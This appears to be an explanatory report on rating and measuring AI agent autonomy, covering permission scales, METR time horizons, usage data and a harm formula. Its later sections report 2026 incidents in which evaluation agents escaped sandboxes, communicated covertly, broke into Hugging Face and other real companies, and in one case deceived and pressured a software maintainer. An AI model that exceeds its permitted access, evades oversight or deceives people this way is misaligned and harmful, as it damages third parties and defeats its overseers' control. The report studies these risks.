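Two systems at ExxonMobil show how this works. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but run it at A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Both run one level below their ceilings, though the framework allows a system to run at its ceiling when the company understands the risks well.

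The ceiling is a company rule, and nothing technical enforces it. Anyone could connect a C2 forecasting model to an automatic ordering system, which would then place orders that nobody had approved. An assessor should not assume that a weak system has modest permissions.

### One system in four configurations

Suppose a research group wants help with a literature review and could set up any of four systems:

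- A is a search engine. It answers one query and stops.
- B gathers and summarises papers on request. The researcher plans the review, hands over some of the reading, and can edit B's notes or take the work back at any time.
- C takes a topic and works for hours. It asks before it buys data or sends email, and otherwise interrupts only if it gets stuck.
- D runs continuously with its own budget and accounts, and may start further copies of itself. The group can read its logs and switch it off.

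B, C and D could all run on the same model. The table scores each system from 0 to 3 on the four dimensions from Chan and colleagues, who give no units. The scores are therefore rough judgements, and only their order within a column is meaningful. The last two columns give each system's level on Feng and colleagues' scale and its level of reach.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | User-role level | Reach |
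|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | L1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | L2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | L4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | L5 | 5 |

Some of these entries are debatable. A gets a 1 for goal-directedness on the assumption that its developers tuned the ranking of results towards a measurable target, such as clicks. A arguably does not belong on a scale for agents, and L1 is the closest fit. C scores only 1 for directness because it cannot make payments or send emails without a person, although it can create files and run code by itself.

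C and D have the same reach, since both can spend money. If the group switched off approval requests for C, C's directness would rise to about D's, even with the same model and tools. None of the four is at L3, but C would be if it regularly asked the researcher which strands of the literature to pursue.

On Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, C would be at A3, because a person approves its consequential actions and the group can undo the rest. C is "level 4" on one five-step scale and "level 3" on another, so anyone who quotes a level needs to name the scale.

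Feng and colleagues require an L5 agent to have an off switch that stops all of its activity, so D fits L5 only if the switch also stops its copies. If some copies run on machines that the switch cannot reach, D no longer meets the definition, and the scale has no higher level for it.

### When the order depends on the weights

D scores at least as high as C on every dimension, C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, so no choice of non-negative weights can reverse this order.

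Other pairs have no such order. Compare two more review systems on planning and directness alone. X designs a month-long review from one sentence but mostly hands its plan to a person to carry out, so it scores (3, 1). Y instantly sends any email the user dictates and does hardly any planning, so it scores (1, 3). If planning has weight w and directness has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

X = 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

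Y = 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

X ranks above Y if w is more than ½, below Y if w is less, and level with Y if w is exactly ½. The right weight depends on what the ranking is for, so it cannot be worked out from the scores. Someone worried about unwanted emails, for example, would give more weight to directness.

The totals also depend on treating every step on a scale as the same size. If we relabelled the top step of directness as 10 instead of 3, then with equal weights Y would score 5.5 and X would score 2, though neither system had changed.

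Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Unranked pairs become more common as we add dimensions. If the scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems scored higher on all n dimensions would be 2 × (½)ⁿ. That is one in two for two dimensions, one in eight for four, and about one in two thousand for twelve. In practice, scores on different dimensions tend to rise together, so more pairs can be ranked than these figures suggest, but an assessor with a twelve-part questionnaire should still expect many pairs that the scores don't rank.

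One way to avoid choosing weights is to classify a system by its highest score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. Any single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, and so does an L5 rating. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages 1.17, so a rule based on averages could easily classify it as low-risk.

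Liu and colleagues also average the scores, which they say helps to separate low risk from medium. Under the rules as stated, however, the average never makes a difference, because a single 2 is enough for the medium tier, and if every score is 1, the average is also 1.

This rule is good at catching a serious risk that an average would hide, but it puts many agents in the top tier. An agent with one score of 3 lands in the same tier as an agent with twelve. C and D would both be in the top tier because they can act on third-party systems, and B arguably would be too, because it reads from them. A group choosing among the three would learn little from their tiers.

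### Common errors

A level of agency probably applies to a model together with its tools, accounts and settings, rather than to the model alone. Rating only the model would give B, C and D the same level. Similarly, SAE International rates the feature in use rather than the car, and a single car can offer features at several levels.

Sellers can benefit from the confusion. *Lost in Definition*, a brief by the Washington think tank CSIS on how governments should define and buy such systems, describes vendors who call simple automation an "agent" to make it sound transformational. Others call a powerful tool-using system an "assistant" and so escape scrutiny. CSIS wants buyers to record where a system sits in the workflow and what it can start without approval.

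People also make the mistake of doing arithmetic with level numbers, such as treating level 4 as twice level 2 or claiming that "our agents average 2.6". SAE International treats its levels as names for different divisions of labour and rules out fractional levels. In the table above, moving from B to C raises the level by two and adds one point on each dimension. Moving from C to D raises the level by only one, yet it adds one point on three dimensions and two on directness.

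Another error is to rate a system by its purpose instead of by what it can access. The usual sign is that the system has more passwords and permissions than its tasks require. Suppose C's instructions tell it to ask before buying data, but it holds a card number that works without approval. Its instructions make it L4, but only its obedience to them stops it from spending as freely as D. The ExxonMobil data agent has stronger limits. The user's identity passes through to each tool, the software caps the number of loops, and the system keeps a log that nobody can alter.

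An approval requirement may also reduce risk less than the level suggests. Feng and colleagues describe a safety test that ranks an L4 agent as safer than an L5 agent because it cannot earn money alone, even though it needs only one simple approval to do so. They conclude that the two carry similar risks. This holds if the user is likely to click "yes", but less so if the user reads the request. Roles can also change after the assessment. Engin and Hand note that when clinicians rarely override an advisory system, it has in effect begun to make the decisions, even if its settings have not changed.

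Rating agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Each specialised agent in the ExxonMobil data system is at C3, but together they find a gap, diagnose its cause and start the repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member. A similar rule for agency levels would rate the ExxonMobil system C3.

Human approval can disappear in the same way, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the request as a "user", even if it is another AI. Suppose D starts twenty copies, each of which must ask D before it spends money. Every copy is then at L4 and has an approver, but no human approves anything. An assessor can detect this by checking whether each approval traces back to a person. If none does, the assessor should rate the whole group as a single L5 system.

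## Measuring how long and how independently a system works

Measurements can replace some of the judgement used to assign a level. A tester can measure an agent's capability by how hard a task it finishes without help. An inspector can read the agent's code to see what it is permitted to do without asking. A company can record how long its customers leave the agent alone in practice. A single product can rate high on one of these measures and low on another.

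### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear criterion for success that a program can check.
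2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and falls back on estimates.
3. METR connects the model to a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
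4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever b is. METR reads its 80% horizon off the same curve.

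A 27-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the model runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new freelancer, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than the official time. The work must also form one connected task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do one each.

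"Half the time" can also mislead, because it doesn't mean the system has an even chance on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it always fails a third of the tasks, retrying can't raise the share it completes above two thirds, whereas three independent attempts with even odds would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

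### From one hour to 27

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5 more than doubled that in August, and in December METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

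The first and last of these figures suggest slightly slower growth than METR's estimate. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is little reason to doubt METR's estimate. In a year, horizons would grow about tenfold at METR's rate and about sevenfold at the slower one.

METR treats the times people take on tasks as exact, though they are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which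 gives a range of 12 to 62 hours for a 27-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to discount some of the early growth, but less reason to discount the climb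 from one hour to 27, which took place above the range where difficulty was flat.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR began to run out of long tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly every task, its 50% point lies beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November figure needed new tasks. Such tasks are expensive because skilled people must attempt them before a model is tested. If two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks, that takes 3,200 hours.

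Human performance also becomes a less useful benchmark. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Further up the scale, there may be tasks that most of the hired experts fail, which would leave few successful completion times to average.

A third difficulty is that a program cannot score much of the work that matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but progress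 on these tasks is difficult to express in hours.

The 27-hour figure therefore applies to well-specified work with checkable answers. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it found in follow-up work that agents perform substantially worse when graded on the whole result rather than only on what a program can check. An assessor also needs a separate test to determine whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, such as copying itself to another machine, because a general horizon doesn't measure this.

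### What a 27-hour horizon implies about reliability

Few people would give their payroll to an agent that gets it right half the time. They would want to know how long a task can be before the agent stops being dependable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate this. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any of which can sink it, so that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains. Success then falls with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life:

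chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

To find the longest task that an agent completes with reliability p, one solves for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

With h = 27 hours, the task length for 80% reliability is 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours. For 99% reliability, it is 27 × 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person more than three working days would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

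METR's own 80% horizons are lower than the half-life model predicts from a constant failure rate. For GPT-5, the predicted horizon is 44 minutes, but METR reported 25 (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model predicts 4 hours 40 minutes at 80%. METR soon corrected a fitting error that affected its measurements, so both estimates are approximate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be about five hours if the ratio between the two were the same as GPT-5's, and about two hours if it were the same as Opus 4.6's.

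Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter, k, to the model. Written in terms of the time horizon, it becomes:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For a 27-hour horizon the difference is large:

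| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate (k = 1) | Longest task, declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 21 minutes, much closer to METR's 25, but the prediction for Opus 4.6 is still about twice METR's figure.

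The correction makes agents look worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. With k at 0.6, it would succeed about once in sixteen. Anyone relying on a dangerous project being too long for a model to complete should use the one-in-sixteen estimate.

GPT-5's results suggest why the failure rate might decline. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and the long tasks an agent completes tend to be those that suit it. Averaging over easy and hard tasks would then produce a declining rate even if the agent failed at a constant rate on each kind.

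Nobody knows how long a task AI systems can complete with 99% reliability, a length called the 99% horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly better, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and says that much useful work needs 99% reliability. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

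### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

OpenAI's published figures on its own researchers' use of agents give some idea of how far METR's horizons apply to ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. If success falls with length, the 50% point for this work is roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Success also varied widely by type of task, with the agents handling 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

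The gap looks wider still at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. The internal estimates are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam's ratios probably overstate the disagreement with METR. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a different benchmark index, and METR's own 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. An 80% horizon of two to five hours is 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible as set, which would lower the success rate at every length, an objection Naam addresses. Even so, a tenfold gap is a strong reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon will hold for messy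 work in a real organisation.

Statements about what a system "can" do are hard to compare with these measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fits this description could still fail more than half of the three-hour tasks, because "can" doesn't specify a success rate and the person directing the agent can help it complete tasks it would fail alone.

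### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public study of how much independence agents have in everyday use. For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic could follow complete sessions and see when the agent started, when it stopped and who stopped it. The study also uses data from the public API, through which other companies build products on Anthropic's models. The API covers a much wider range of uses, but there Anthropic could examine only individual actions, of which it sampled 998,481.

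Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The growth was in the very longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it then declined somewhat because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in a different mix of people, and because users returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

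Turn length is a rough measure of independence. A faster model looks less autonomous because it finishes the same job sooner, and a model looks more autonomous when a user gives it a harder job. Anthropic acknowledges both effects but could not separate them.

This study also found that experienced users individually approve fewer actions but interrupt more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift to active monitoring.

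That seems plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting a setting. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more than average from the start. And an interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but not how many mistakes went unnoticed.

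The agent also contributes to oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Whether it asked at the right moments is unknown.

On the public API, human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits. Claude also rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks on whether a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Few groups scored high on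 both. This may be because people give agents less freedom where mistakes would do more harm, so the pattern doesn't show that autonomy would be safe for riskier actions.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It argues this partly because the longest turns lengthened gradually, without jumps when new models came out. Also, between August and December 2025, success on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These are reasonable grounds for the conclusion, but they come from one company's coding product.

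The study also compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns in its own data, which lasted about 42 minutes. This comparison adds very little, as Anthropic mostly concedes. METR's figure is how long the work would take a person, while the study's is how long the agent ran. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would account for the apparent gap.

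Newer data mainly measure how much people use agents, rather than how independently the agents work. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and puts average use at 20 hours a week. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI do about three days' work for every day a human researcher works. Since one researcher can run several agents at once, the total could triple without any single agent working longer unattended.

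### Reading permissions from the code

Running an agent to see how independently it behaves costs money, and if the agent is dangerous, the test itself can do harm. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose instead to read the agent's orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools, to other agents and to people. They score this code for impact (what the agent can do to its surroundings) and oversight (how people can supervise it). They demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source Microsoft framework for combining several agents.

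AutoGen suits this approach because developers have to write down many of the relevant choices. One setting determines whether an agent asks for human input at every turn, only when it is about to finish, or never. Others limit how many replies it can give in a row and determine whether the code it writes runs inside an isolated container. If an agent never asks for input, has no reply limit and runs its code directly on the company's server, an inspector can give it a high autonomy score without running the agent.

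An inspector can repeat this for many agents before any of them goes live. It also catches things a demonstration could miss, such as a payment tool the agent happened not to use.

However, the code is an incomplete record of permissions. An agent's password may give it access to more of a database than its instructions mention, and only the database's settings will show that. In products such as Claude Code, users choose how much to approve while the program is running, so two people with identical code can have agents that work with very different degrees of independence. A line of code that requires approval shows only that somebody must click a button, and approval fatigue can lead people to click by reflex. Inspecting the code also doesn't show how well the model will perform. A developer who switches to a stronger model may change only one line of code, and the score may stay the same.

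### Reporting capability, permission and use together

A single "autonomy level" would hide differences between what a system can do, what it is allowed to do, and how people use it. Suppose a company runs a coding agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time. The company's settings require approval before the agent publishes any code, and staff usually interrupt or redirect it within a minute. The agent is very autonomous in capability, moderately autonomous in permission, and hardly autonomous in use.

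| | What to report | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% and 80% time horizons, the kind of task, the model and harness, the date | A new model, a better harness |
| Permission | Tools, accounts, spending limits, and which actions need a person's approval | A change of settings or passwords |
| Use | Typical and longest unattended runs, share of sessions with automatic approval, rate of interruptions | Habit, workload, a new group of users |

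The gaps between the rows are often the most informative part. If capability is far above permission, safety depends on the restrictions holding, so somebody should test them. If permission is far above capability, the company has given broad access to a system that will often fail. If permission is far above use, present experience is little guide to what would happen if staff got busy and stopped watching, because the agent could start running unattended without anyone changing a setting.

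An assessor estimating how much harm an agent could do should start from what it is capable of and permitted to do, because how people use it can change quickly. Actual use is a better guide to how much harm it is doing now. In both cases, the longest runs matter more than the median. For example, Claude Code's median turn lasted 45 seconds, but some turns lasted 45 minutes.

The capability row goes out of date fastest. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons will be about three times as long in six months. A company that upgrades its model without reviewing its other settings will then have changed the agent without recording any change in what it may do.

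## Estimating how much harm a more agentic system can do

Suppose literature-review systems B, C and D, which all run on the same model, misread a price list and take a $4,000 dataset for a $40 one. B, which works on request, puts the wrong price in its notes, where the researcher may or may not notice it. C asks for permission to buy the dataset, so the researcher has a chance to look at the invoice. D has its own budget and buys the dataset before anyone can check the price.

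### How agency turns errors into losses

People who carry out a system's suggestions often filter them without meaning to. Someone typing in card details, for example, sees the total even if nobody told them to check it. A developer who connects the system directly to the shop removes this safeguard, perhaps without knowing it existed.

Agents also act faster than people. If the chance that an action is harmful stays the same, an agent that takes ten times as many actions per hour will take ten times as many harmful ones. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. At ten seconds per event, one person would need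 about 47 hours to read them.

An agent's access limits how much harm a single error can do. An agent that can only read a calendar might leak some appointments, while one with full access to its owner's computer could leak or delete everything on it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent using the open-source framework OpenClaw can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on the personal computer where its owner installs it. They ran their agents on separate machines so they could grant access to one service at a time. Broad access also makes an agent a better target, because anyone who tricks it can exploit that access.

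Some actions are irreversible. A company cannot recall a leaked customer list the way it can replace a leaked password. Anthropic's study of everyday use classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, but the number of such actions also depends on how fast a system acts. At 0.8%, a system taking 200 actions an hour would take one or two irreversible actions every hour.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and the agent takes 200 an hour, a one-hour run has about a 2% chance of including a harmful action, and a 34-hour run has about a 49% chance. This assumes that errors are independent, but an agent builds on its earlier conclusions. If C decides in the first hour that a discredited study is sound, it may spend the next ten hours looking for papers that fit. Shapira and colleagues warn that small conceptual mistakes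 can grow into irreversible actions in this way.

Vague goals are another problem, because the agent has to fill the gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race, because collecting targets was what its developers had rewarded. A person would have known that the point was to finish. In real tasks, users may forbid some shortcuts but are unlikely to think of all of them.

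Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses. If twenty different people each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a contract, they will almost never all misread it. If twenty copies of a model have the same instructions and each also has a 1% chance of misreading it, they might all do so nearly 1% of the time. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a company that can recover from one bad purchase a week may not survive twenty in the same minute.

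### A rough estimate of expected harm

A simple formula combines most of these effects:

expected harm per hour = a × p × u × L

Here a is the number of actions per hour, p is the chance that an action is harmful, u is the share of harmful actions that nobody catches in time, and L is the average loss from those uncaught actions. Averaging over all harmful actions instead would make L too low if people mostly catch the minor mistakes.

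The numbers below are invented and only show how the formula behaves. D's figures are for five copies running at once, each as fast as C.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour (a) | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an action is harmful (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share not caught in time (u) | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Average loss (L) | $50 | $100 | $500 |
| **Expected harm per hour** | **$0.01** | **$0.80** | **$40** |
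| Hours of work per week | 5 | 20 | 168 |
| **Expected harm per week** | **$0.05** | **$16** | **$6,720** |

D's expected harm per hour is 4,000 times B's, although the model is no more error-prone. D takes 50 times as many actions per hour, people miss eight times as large a share of its harmful actions, and each missed action does ten times as much harm. D also runs continuously, so its expected harm per week is more than 100,000 times B's.

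Such a crude estimate is better for comparing changes than for predicting losses. If the group capped D's purchases so that the average loss fell to $50, the expected harm would fall to $672 a week. Setting a cap is much easier than getting the same reduction from a better model, which would have to make a tenth as many harmful errors.

The average can hide the outcomes that matter most. If one in 10,000 of D's uncaught errors costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing, the average loss is still $500. D makes about 700 uncaught errors a year, so it has about a 93% chance of causing no losses in its first year. The group would probably conclude that D was safe and give it a bigger budget.

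The formula also treats p, the chance that an action is harmful, as the same for every action. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that this chance depends heavily on the situation, particularly on whether the agent is stuck.

### An impossible task and 1,200 agents

The Hugging Face break-in began as an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended.

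Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They got around the sandbox, found a way to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased OpenAI research model.

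The agents did not need to attack anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the scoring program to check how they had got each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include that check, and OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

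Persistence seems to have mattered more here than any other dimension of agency, since an agent that gave up more easily would have failed the test and done no harm. The 198 unsolved tasks were about a fifth of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

The agents then spread the behaviour by communicating with each other. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

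Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and left, so copies of a model don't always fail alike. In this case, a few agents found a harmful strategy and hundreds of others adopted it. This is arguably worse than independent failure because each discovery helped all of them.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also reached systems at a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

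People missed several chances to stop it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team fixed the faults it could see. The people leading that response didn't know about the messages, so the tests resumed and the agents soon found new ways to communicate. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. A few days later, an alert at OpenAI led to the answer, and OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21.

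METR's account is unusually detailed, but its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only about a week of activity. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. The counts are approximate, though an error of a few hundred messages would not change the conclusions.

### Long runs on a false assumption

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs and reports three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. These cases also occurred during flag-hunting exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

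Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then entered more of the company's systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

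These runs show how an early conclusion can affect later decisions. Mythos 5 noted near the start that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never reconsidered. When real systems began to install the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first considered this mainly an operational failure, in which the models had acted on false information. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic also regrets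 inferring the model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead much less often when Anthropic added them. Clearer goals would therefore reduce the risk from some models more than others. The unreleased model decided to stop, but it carried on with the attack in most of the reruns, which makes that decision less encouraging.

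The September assessment added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. The runs in all four cases lasted 10 to 34 hours. Long-term planning mattered, since publishing the package took many steps and several changes of approach. The underspecified goal mattered too, because the instructions specified what to find but didn't limit where the models could look.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

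In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval was needed. The volunteer refused. When a bystander called the code malicious, the agent denied it (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks faulty instructions played a part, because in some runs they made the task look impossible within the rules. But some agents that had everything they needed also broke the rules.

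AISI found no resulting harm, but says the agents narrowly failed in several cases. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. Agents can therefore pass on a harmful strategy even when they run one after another.

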